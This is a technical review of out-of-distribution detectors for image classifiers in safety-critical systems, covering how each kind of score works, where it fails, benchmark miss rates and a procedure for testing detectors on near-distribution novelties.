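Some safety engineers doubt that a full calculation is worth attempting. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, observe that industry typically neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for a whole system. Safety cases instead combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as rainy, windy nights, and keeps a separate failure estimate for each, with a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as data come in. It weights the estimates by how often each situation is likely to occur. The method would expose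 a shift towards night-time driving, but it cannot give a failure rate for a situation that nobody listed.

Replacing some testing with a detector is acceptable only for some values of *q*, so a developer cannot justify it by qualitative reasoning alone.

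## How each kind of detector computes its score, and what it cannot see

Whether a detector can reach a required rate such as 90% depends on what its score measures. Most detectors build on an already trained image classifier. The classifier first turns an image into features, a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that measure how strongly various learned patterns appear in the image. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A cat-dog classifier cannot answer "neither", so it labels any picture as a cat or a dog and gives that label a probability.

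### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score uses the highest of those probabilities, the maximum softmax probability. If f_i is the logit for class i:

p_i = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

s(x) = 1 − max_i p_i

This score relies on the classifier being unsure about objects missing from its training data, but softmax can give them high confidence because it compares the known classes only with one another. Suppose the cat-dog classifier receives a picture of an aeroplane and produces logits of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Its confidence is e^6 / (e^6 + e^1) = 0.993, so the strangeness score is only 0.007 and the picture passes. If pointed shapes count towards "cat" and the aeroplane has pointed wings, 0.993 is a reasonable measure of how much better "cat" fits than "dog".

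Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 11 and 6 give the same 0.993 as 6 and 1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. In its simplest form the energy is

E(x) = −log Σ_i e^(f_i)

which is −6.01 for the first pair of logits and −11.01 for the second. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the energy itself can serve as the strangeness score. If real cats usually score around −11, the aeroplane now stands out. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of novel images, energy reduced the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%.

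Both scores can miss an unfamiliar object, because logits add up evidence for the known classes. A photograph of a familiar car with an unfamiliar obstacle beside it can still produce a high "car" logit.

The evidence for a class can also grow without limit. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a very common type of network, whose output consists of linear pieces joined together. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays within a single linear piece, where each logit is a straight-line function of α. The gap between the two highest logits then grows in proportion to α, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. If the logits are 0.5α and 0.3α, for example, the confidence is 0.88 at α = 10 and indistinguishable from 1 at α = 100. Energy does no better, since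 it falls to about −50 at α = 100, which a detector would score as extremely familiar.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It matters more for sensor readings without a fixed range. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence. For this type of network, the extra class dominates far from the training data. The extra class would not necessarily help with the aeroplane, because its pixel values are ordinary.

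### Distances between features

A second family of detectors looks at the features before the classifier reduces them to logits. For the Mahalanobis distance, developers compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how familiar inputs spread around those averages. With φ(x) for the features of x, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to that spread:

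s(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

In a class with two features, an average of (0, 0) and unit covariance (each feature has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated), a novel object at (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2. If familiar inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, as the method assumes, the threshold that accepts 95% of them is 5.99. The object passes, and about 37% of familiar inputs lie further out. If familiar inputs had a variance of only 0.1 in the second feature, the same object would score 1 + 10 = 11 and the detector would flag it. To flag a novel object, the detector therefore needs a feature in which the object differs from familiar inputs and those inputs vary little.

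Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many networks the length of the feature vector varies far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. They also found that inputs with short vectors get low strangeness scores whether or not they are familiar. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce short vectors because they activate the network only weakly, so they can pass as familiar. On one network, the detector failed 14 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images, where accepting 10% or more of the images counted as a failure. Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance. With that change, the detector failed none of the tests on the same network.

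Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They store the features of training images and score a new image by its distance to the closest ones, often the k-th closest. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, note that the system has to keep and search a reference set, and developers have to maintain it as the data change. The object at (1, 1) would still pass if enough training images lay around that point.

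Bounding boxes require less computation. The developer records the lowest and highest value of each feature within a group of training images, and the detector flags any input that falls outside this box. A box can include regions with no training data. For example, if two features always rise together from 0 to 1, the box accepts (1, 0), even though that combination never occurred in training. Yahiaoui and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting each class into tighter groups, and they replace the yes-or-no decision with a count of the features that fall outside their range.

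### Reconstruction error and likelihood

Some detectors use a separate model of the familiar data instead of the classifier. One such model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Developers train the autoencoder on familiar inputs and expect it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the strangeness score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the input and x̂ is the rebuilt version.

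*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct an input well even when it is very far from the training data. Suppose all the training points lie on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a linear autoencoder compresses each point to its position along that line. It reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5, which would raise an alarm. But it reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, because that point lies further along the same line. The paper also demonstrates the problem in non-linear autoencoders, with experiments on tabular and image data.

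A generative model estimates a probability density p(x) for the training data, and a detector can use −log p(x) as its strangeness score. This score can rank unfamiliar images as less strange than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. Photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set averaged 3.464, while images of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, and the model gave a typical house number a density roughly 2^3300 times that of a typical test photograph.

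Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. The effect also appeared when models were trained on clothing images and tested on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, so a developer who tested only in that direction would have concluded that the method worked.

Part of the explanation is that a high density at a point does not mean inputs often occur there. In a Gaussian with 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest at the origin, but almost every sample lies about 32 units away (the square root of 1,000). An input near the origin would get a very high density score even though it resembles none of the samples. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect in one class of models to the location and variance of the two datasets and the curvature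 of the learned density.

A detector could instead test whether an input is typical, for instance whether its distance from the origin is near 32. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that somebody still has to choose which quantity to measure. The origin looks atypical if the detector measures distance, but typical if it measures the average of the input's 1,000 values.

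They also argue that a better model of the familiar data is not necessarily a better detector. In their one-dimensional example, familiar and novel inputs follow Gaussians with variance 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred very far to the left, gives 0.921, because it ranks inputs further to the right as stranger, and the novel inputs lie to the right. A developer would need to know where novel inputs would appear to choose the wrong model deliberately. Newer generators have not removed the difficulty. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. It failed badly at detecting pictures of textures, which it could often rebuild accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

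### Ensembles and image-text models

Eilers and colleagues measured disagreement in their gridworld ensemble by counting votes. For classifiers that output probabilities, a common score takes the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the members' predictions. If one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the averaged prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the score is 0.92 bits. If both members give 0.5, as they might for an ambiguous picture, the score is zero because their predictions are the same.

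The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. If they all learned that pointed shapes mean "cat", they will all label an aeroplane a cat. Adding training data from familiar classes can also make the score less useful. In theory, as the training set grows, the range of models consistent with it shrinks and disagreement disappears, even though novel objects still exist. Li and colleagues saw this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that represented uncertainty about its last layer. As they added training data, its detection performance fell towards that of a single model.

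Image-text models differ in that they can use names for things the classifier has never seen. Such a model, the best known being CLIP, places pictures and phrases in a shared space where a picture should lie close to its description. A detector compares the image with the names of the known classes and with a list of possible outliers. The strangeness score is the share of probability that goes to the outlier names. Suppose the scaled similarities are 28 for "cat", 25 for "dog" and 31 for the outlier name "aeroplane". Softmax gives "aeroplane" 0.95, and the detector raises an alarm. Without "aeroplane" on the list, "cat" gets 0.95 and the detector accepts the picture.

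This helps when engineers can name the hazards, but it requires them to list unforeseen inputs, which a detector was supposed to make unnecessary. The model must also be able to distinguish the things named. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, caution that CLIP may be less reliable for fine distinctions, such as variants of aircraft, and for industrial defects, such as a scratch on a known part.

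### Do the features contain the answer?

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier have a common fault that no scoring formula can repair. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so its features and logits may lack the information needed to tell those classes from everything else. Distance scores measure whether the features are unusual, and softmax scores measure whether the choice of label is uncertain, but neither directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

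The simplest demonstration uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it labels with 95% accuracy. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require features that tell cats from dogs, and when the classifier was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Output scores can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

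Li and colleagues measured how much information is missing in larger classifiers, using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network and each set of novel images, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate familiar features from novel ones using labelled examples that a detector in service would not have. They tested the oracle on held-out images and treated one minus its AUROC as the irreducible error, which no feature-based detector could remove. On the more challenging datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar and novel features.

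"Irreducible" is somewhat too strong for this measurement. The oracle draws a flat boundary through the features of one layer, so a curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate more of the images. The oracle still has an advantage over most detectors in use, because it was trained on the kind of novelty it must find.

Even when the features contain the information needed to detect a novel object, a detector may have no way to select the relevant ones. Suppose a classifier has 100 independent features, each with variance 1, and a novel object differs in only one of them, by four standard deviations. On that feature alone the squared distance is 16, far above the threshold of 3.84 that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Over all 100 features the threshold is about 124, but the object's score averages only about 115, with 16 from the relevant feature and 99 from ordinary variation in the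 rest, so the detector will usually accept the object as familiar.

Li and colleagues measured how much such irrelevant features weaken detection. They analysed familiar and novel images together, reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combined directions, and kept whichever number gave the best Mahalanobis detector. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer networks, this gain accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle. But the selection used the novel images, and directions chosen to detect one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot select them once and rely on them for unknown hazards.

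Output scores measure uncertainty about the label, so they can flag familiar images and miss novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is rightly uncertain. Output scores barely separated these familiar pictures from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. They were also close to chance at detecting pictures of stripes, an unfamiliar category that the classifiers often labelled with confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confident labels on novel inputs near the training distribution.

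### What better training and better scores can repair

In outlier exposure, developers collect examples of unfamiliar things and train the classifier to be uncertain about them. This can work very well on benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier with a large collection of other images, the average FPR@95 of the energy score fell from 33% to 3.3%.

Li and colleagues accept that outlier exposure improves detection of most novel classes, but in their experiment it did not help with handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed familiar classes in a changed style or with degraded quality. That is a serious objection to using it in a car, which should still recognise a pedestrian in fog rather than only raise an alarm.

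Developers can also add an "anything else" class to the classifier. Li and colleagues trained such a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It was good at assigning bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A stronger reply is to use larger models trained on more varied data, which learn more features than any one task needs. Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps. But with the largest model they tested, the irreducible error on their hardest ImageNet comparison was still above 5%, which means the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width, even an AUROC of 0.95 means missing about 25% of novel inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. Some of the gains from scale also came from models pre-trained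 on the collection that the "novel" test images came from, so a reviewer should ask what data a pre-trained model was trained on.

Hybrid scores combine features and logits so that one might catch what the other misses. Li and colleagues tested two hybrids, the published method ViM and a simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores. For many models, both improved detection of texture images, but neither consistently beat simpler methods on other datasets. When the features of familiar and novel inputs overlap, both parts of a hybrid fail, because the classifier computes the logits from those features.

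Li and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis++. It substantially corrects a fault caused by vector length, but their argument does not depend on that fault. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of novel images. The table gives average miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
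| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM (hybrid) | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Energy's large advantage over softmax on CIFAR-10 does not appear here. Mahalanobis++ is clearly the best on average, but it detects about 65%, far below the 90% the earlier example required. Even with the most favourable of the 44 classifiers, it missed 17.7%. Dividing by length cannot add a feature the classifier never learned, so the dogs that overlap with cats would probably remain a problem.

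### Recent comparisons

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports the point about missing knowledge with different data. Over 19 settings with documents, text and images, a linear reader trained on labelled novel examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data matched it. The gap was small for one held-out type of document, the memo, where the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.937 against the reader's 0.985. It was much larger for a held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the reader 0.88. The argument by Li and colleagues is thus a good reason not to assume that a detector will work on a new hazard, but it does not show that detectors are useless on every hazard.

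Balachandran began with a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, much worse than guessing, because of a mistake in the test. The memos were supposed to be novel, but they were in both the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After the classifier was retrained without memos, the same detector scored 0.911. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the data before concluding that the method failed.

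Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores across several network types and datasets and found that no family was best everywhere. On older, convolutional networks, scores based on logits did best when the novel images were similar to the training data, and scores based on feature geometry did relatively better as the images became more different. On fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how badly a simplified description of the familiar features fitted the new image. Mahalanobis++ was rarely among the leading scores on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it was the best choice more often than any other score, in 34% of cases.

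They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new classifier from the geometry of its features alone, without any novel images. Between two closely related convolutional networks, the prediction worked much better than always using the same detector. On 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same length. A developer therefore cannot choose a detector from a published ranking and assume its detection rate will be the same on another model.

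## Test the detector on novelties close to the training data

Detectors do best on novelties far from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A house number differs from a cat in shape, texture, colour and background, so almost any feature is enough to detect it. The unlisted objects that a car or robot encounters are often much closer to the training data. An unfamiliar road sign, for example, may differ from a familiar one only in its symbol.

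Test images far from the training data often also come from a different source, with different framing and resolution, and the detector may be reacting to those differences. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a class in their network's training data. The network's label did not change, but the picture's rank on two detectors' familiarity scores fell by almost 40%. They also found that, among groups of images at similar measured distances from the training set, recent detectors flagged unusual renditions of familiar objects more readily than ordinary photographs of new objects. A low miss rate on images of house numbers may therefore be due more to the change in style than to the change in object.

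Whether a test set counts as distant also depends on the training data. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped test sets by measured distance, images of house numbers fell in the middle group for classifiers trained on CIFAR photographs and in the far group for classifiers trained on TinyImageNet, a more varied collection. A developer therefore cannot assume that a test set labelled "near" in somebody else's benchmark is near their own training data.

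### Novelties hidden inside ImageNet

One of the hardest current tests uses mislabelled photographs from ImageNet itself. An earlier project, ReImageNet, rechecked all 50,000 photographs in the validation set and left 2,597 without a class. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched those 2,597 for objects outside the 1,000 classes.

Two trained annotators judged each image independently. They had a description written by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the classes that an image-text model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. They could call the image novel, familiar or ambiguous, and they had to give a novel image a specific name. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

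They accepted 655 images, showing 522 kinds of object, as novel. Another 962 showed a familiar class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as belonging to no class, 197 contained a familiar object, so one round of expert labelling was not enough.

Slightly more than half of the 655 images show something closely related to the class on their original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others have a less closely related label, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool. All of them were collected the same way as the familiar images, so differences in style give a detector little help.

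Rozumnyi and colleagues paired eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 detectors, including the softmax, energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores. They also tried eight image-text models, with and without a list of outlier names. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Model and detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 (an older classifier), best of 21 detectors | 80.2% |
| EVA02-L, best of 21 detectors | 65.0% |
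| DINOv3-7B, relative Mahalanobis++ | 64.4% |
| SigLIP2-g (image-text), known class names only | 71.8% |
| The same, with outlier names from a dictionary | 68.9% |
| The same, with near-sibling names from GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| The same, with both lists | 51.2% |
| The same, given the true names of the novel objects | 6.0% |

The best supervised result, 64.4%, came from a frozen network of 6.7 billion parameters with a newly trained last layer. Its detector takes the Mahalanobis++ distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. Rozumnyi and colleagues later tried 22 more classifiers, and none did better.

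The 51% came from asking GPT-5.4 to name, for each known class, 20 things that a camera could easily confuse with it, which produced about 19,600 outlier names. Adding dictionary words made almost no difference, because the dictionary method picks words far from every known class. With the true names, the miss rate fell to 6%, so the image-text model can tell most of these objects apart if it is given their names.

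Sibling names can also make a detector worse on distant novelties. Averaged over the eight image-text models, they cut the miss rate on the new images from 74.6% with dictionary words to 58.6%. But on a set of distant plant photographs, the miss rate was 40.4% with sibling names and 1.2% with dictionary words. A developer who improves a detector on near novelties therefore has to test it again on distant ones.

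With 655 images, the 95% confidence interval around each figure is just under 4 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be somewhat below 51%. The experiment favours the detectors because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best one for each model after seeing the results, and because GPT-5.4 supplied both the sibling names and some of the evidence behind the true labels. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, which works against the detectors, since accepting a black-footed cat is partly justified if the classifier learned "lynx" partly from images of that species. These effects seem too small to close the gap to the 10% miss rate that the earlier example allowed.

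### How much easier the other benchmarks are

*In or Out?* introduced NINCO, a test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its makers checked every image for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because many images in older test sets contained them. In random samples of 400 images, they found such objects in 59.5% of those from a widely used set of places and 57.0% of those from a set of species. One class treated as novel was "hayfield", although ImageNet has a class for hay.

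NINCO is also part of OpenOOD, a standard collection that divides its test sets into near and far. For ImageNet, the near sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The next table, from Rozumnyi and colleagues, gives the miss rate of the best of the 21 detectors on each set.

| Test set | ResNet50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 31.4% | 1.2% |
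| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

With EVA02-L, the miss rate on the new images is 3.8 times the rate on NINCO. The newer model cuts the miss rate by 42 percentage points on NINCO but by only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so a supplier's detector could improve greatly on a "near" benchmark and still miss most close siblings.

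Some of the older figures are too pessimistic because SSB-hard and Textures still contain many familiar objects, which a good detector should accept. On small, cleaned samples, EVA02-L's miss rate falls to 24.0% for SSB-hard and 9.7% for Textures.

ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes, avoids most of this contamination, partly because Yang and colleagues left out all living things, whose categories overlap in confusing ways. Animals make up 58% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 networks in 2023, and the newer scores detected new classes hardly any better than maximum softmax probability did.

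The comparison also shows that AUROC can be a poor guide to the miss rate. On another older set, IN1k-OOD, EVA02-L has a best AUROC of 83.3% and a miss rate of 48.2%. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the AUROC is slightly higher, at 84.2%, but the miss rate rises to 65.0%.

### Obstacles on the road

Road-obstacle detectors appear to do far better. They score how unusual each pixel is, so that a car can locate lost cargo or an animal in its lane. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares them on two test sets: the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan (388 obstacles in 327 images) and a version of LostAndFound (1,709 obstacles in 1,043 images).

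In this field, FPR95 is the per-pixel false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of obstacle pixels. The F1 score in the table measures detection of whole objects. It penalises both missed and false obstacles, and a perfect score is 100.

| Detector | SegmentMeIfYouCan: false alarms | F1 | LostAndFound: false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 0.08% | 57.4 | 22.57% | 59.3 |
| UEM | 0.10% | 43.3 | 1.45% | 46.5 |
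| LR | 0.20% | 78.4 | 100% | 72.6 |
| PixOOD | 0.30% | 50.8 | 4.46% | 44.4 |

The pixel figures on SegmentMeIfYouCan have since improved a little. A comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, July 2026) lists three detectors with false alarm rates between 0.05% and 0.07%. These rates do not contradict the ImageNet results, because a detector on SegmentMeIfYouCan mostly has to tell an object from the road surface around it, which is easier than telling a tuba from a French horn.

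Pixel figures can also be high when a detector misses most of the objects. Suppose a test contains one large obstacle of 9,500 pixels and ten small ones of 50 pixels each. A detector that finds only the large one catches 95% of the obstacle pixels but misses ten of the eleven obstacles. In the table, RbA has the lowest false alarm rate on SegmentMeIfYouCan but a much lower F1 score than LR. LR has to flag everything to catch 95% of the LostAndFound obstacle pixels, probably because it gives some obstacles no outline at all. Shoeb and colleagues also note that the SegmentMeIfYouCan evaluation sets the threshold for its object scores using the test labels, which a developer would not have once the system is in service.

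Both tests score only the road area. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a smaller version of PixOOD with and without that restriction. On LostAndFound, its false alarm rate was 1.81% within the road area and 70.49% over the full frame, because it flagged much of the surroundings. A car could use a separate network to find the road and ignore everything else, but it would then miss any obstacle that this network excluded from the road area.

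Their railway test used 1,800 full frames with artificial obstacles, such as a cow on the tracks, and the lowest false alarm rate was about 30%. They also made the detector fast enough for an embedded computer, at 13 milliseconds per frame for images 640 pixels wide. The 1.81% is for images 2,048 pixels wide, so the two figures cannot be used together in a safety case.

Some road hazards are familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the lane instead of on the verge. Mu and colleagues argue that current detectors struggle with these hazards because they rely on unusual textures. They made more than 6,000 training images by moving background objects onto the road. Adding these images raised average precision on the RoadAnomaly test set from 92.1% to 94.1%. That score covers all the obstacles in the set, so it does not measure how well the detector finds misplaced cones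 in particular.

Cars also use object detectors, which draw a box around each thing they find and label it. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested whether OOD scores on those boxes identify unknown objects. Near unknowns, such as a fox for a detector trained to label dogs, were the most likely to receive a familiar label, and the OOD methods identified only about 14% of them. The share was even lower for the most distant unknowns, about 3% to 9%, because the object detector usually drew no box around them and the OOD methods had nothing to score.

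In this setting, distant novelties are harder to find than close ones. In one earlier test set, an object detector drew no box in 59% of the images, and the usual metrics left those images out. A fair test has to count an object that gets no box as a miss.

### Building a near-distribution test

These results suggest a procedure, which a developer of a German traffic-sign reader might follow like this.

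For each sign the model was trained to recognise, engineers first list the things most easily mistaken for it, such as foreign versions, redesigned signs, temporary signs, or a sign printed on the back of a lorry. They will find some of these in the hazard analysis and the model's errors. They can get more from a language model, using a prompt like the one Rozumnyi and colleagues wrote to request siblings at the same level of detail and exclude broader categories. One run is not enough, since Rozumnyi and colleagues requested 20 names per class and got about 74 different names per class by merging ten runs. Engineers then mark the items that could lead to harm.

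Next, developers need pictures, preferably from the system's own cameras so that the detector can't pass just by detecting a difference in image style. Where pictures are hard to get, developers can retrain the model without a sign they already have and treat that sign as novel. They must also remove it from the detector's reference data, or they will repeat the mistake in Balachandran's memo test. This method takes little work, but it tests a retrained model instead of the one that will go into service, so withheld signs should supplement collected ones.

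At least two people should then check every image independently, as was done for Fi-ImageNet-1k, and record how many images they discarded as ambiguous. NINCO excludes any picture that also contains a familiar object, such as a flying fox with oranges in the background. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but on a real street an unfamiliar sign often hangs next to a familiar one, so a sign reader's test should keep such pictures in a separate group.

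The developer has to choose the detector and the threshold before running the final test. The developer can set the threshold using familiar images alone. Any novel images used to choose between detectors should contain different kinds of novelty from those in the final test. Picking the best of 21 detectors after the test, as benchmark papers do, is a reasonable way to show how hard the test is, but it overstates what a system with one fixed detector would achieve.

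Finally, the report should give the miss rate for each kind of novelty, with a confidence interval. If a test covers ten kinds in equal numbers and the detector misses every example of one kind and none of the others, the average miss rate is only 10%. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate for one kind is below 10%, the developer needs 29 examples with no misses (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047), or 46 examples with one miss. The examples have to be separate signs, not frames of the same one.

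By this standard, Fi-ImageNet-1k has too few images per kind, with 655 images for 522 kinds. NINCO has about 92 images per class. If a detector misses 9 of 92, the interval for its miss rate runs from about 5% to 18%. That is wide, but 92 images are enough to reveal a kind that the detector hardly ever flags. Even a good result covers only the kinds on the list, and extending it to others requires a separate argument.

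### Hard tests and rare inputs

A developer may object, with some justification, that these benchmarks are built to be hard. Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only images that people had already mislabelled, so a larger share of its novelties are confusing than we would expect a car to meet. The classes in NINCO are not a random sample either, and the NINCO paper says that nobody can draw one, because there is no list of everything that might turn up.

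But the risk depends on both how often close siblings occur and how often the detector misses them, and a hard benchmark is evidence only about the miss rate. Suppose one novel input in ten is a close sibling, and the detector misses 64% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.9%, which exceeds the 10% allowed in the earlier example. If only one novel input in a hundred is a close sibling, the overall rate is 5.6% and the detector passes.

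The developer can therefore answer a bad result on near novelties by showing that they are rare in service, or that mistaking them does no harm, as with most confusions between diesel and electric locomotives. Either answer needs its own evidence, from fleet recordings or the hazard analysis, because a low average miss rate on images far from the training data cannot support it.

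## Test whether the detector catches the model's confident errors

A detector that flagged every unfamiliar sign that resembles a familiar one would still leave a gap in the safety argument, because models also get familiar inputs wrong. Guérin and colleagues gave single-photograph examples of the mismatch between unfamiliarity and error: their model recognised a very bright cat but misread an ordinary frog. The mismatch also appears in larger sets of photographs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 ordinary photographs from the collection that had supplied its training data. At their settings, it found 64.3% of the people in these photographs and 66.1% in pictures with rain, snow or fog, which they treat as out-of-distribution. A perfect OOD detector would have rejected all the bad-weather pictures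 and accepted all the ordinary ones, even though YOLOv8 did slightly better on the bad-weather pictures.

In an older aviation case, a monitor's designers equated unusual data with faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. Its monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. The roll rates were real, and the resulting automatic reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

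A reviewer therefore needs both the detector's miss rate on unfamiliar inputs and its miss rate on wrong outputs. The second is closer to the harm. It is also easier to define, because developers can find wrong outputs by running the model on labelled data, without deciding where the training distribution ends.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

In a 2022 study, Guérin and colleagues measured how much the two targets differ. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine OOD datasets, making 27 pairings. In a third of these, the OOD data contained new kinds of object. Another third used brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and the rest used adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make a network fail. They tested each pairing on two networks, for a total of 54 experiments.

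Labels showing which images were OOD made it possible to simulate a perfect OOD detector. In the median experiment with new objects, the detector let through more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the images were degraded or attacked.

Their accuracy figures for brightened images help explain the difference. The network misclassifies about 6% of ordinary test images and 45% of strongly brightened ones. With 10,000 of each, it makes about 600 errors on the ordinary images and 4,500 on the bright ones. A perfect OOD detector accepts every ordinary image and rejects every bright one, so it misses the 600 errors, or 12% of the total, and rejects 5,500 correct answers. If the OOD images show new objects instead, the network gets all 10,000 wrong, and the same 600 errors are 6% of the total.

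These percentages depend heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel, which is still a high rate for most cars. The network gets all 100 of those wrong and makes 594 errors on the rest, so a perfect OOD detector would miss 86% of all errors.

The ranking of real monitors also changed with the task. The study compared six, including softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and bounding-box monitors. The bounding-box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it had no such clear lead at finding OOD images. A developer who chose from an OOD ranking could therefore pick a monitor that catches fewer errors.

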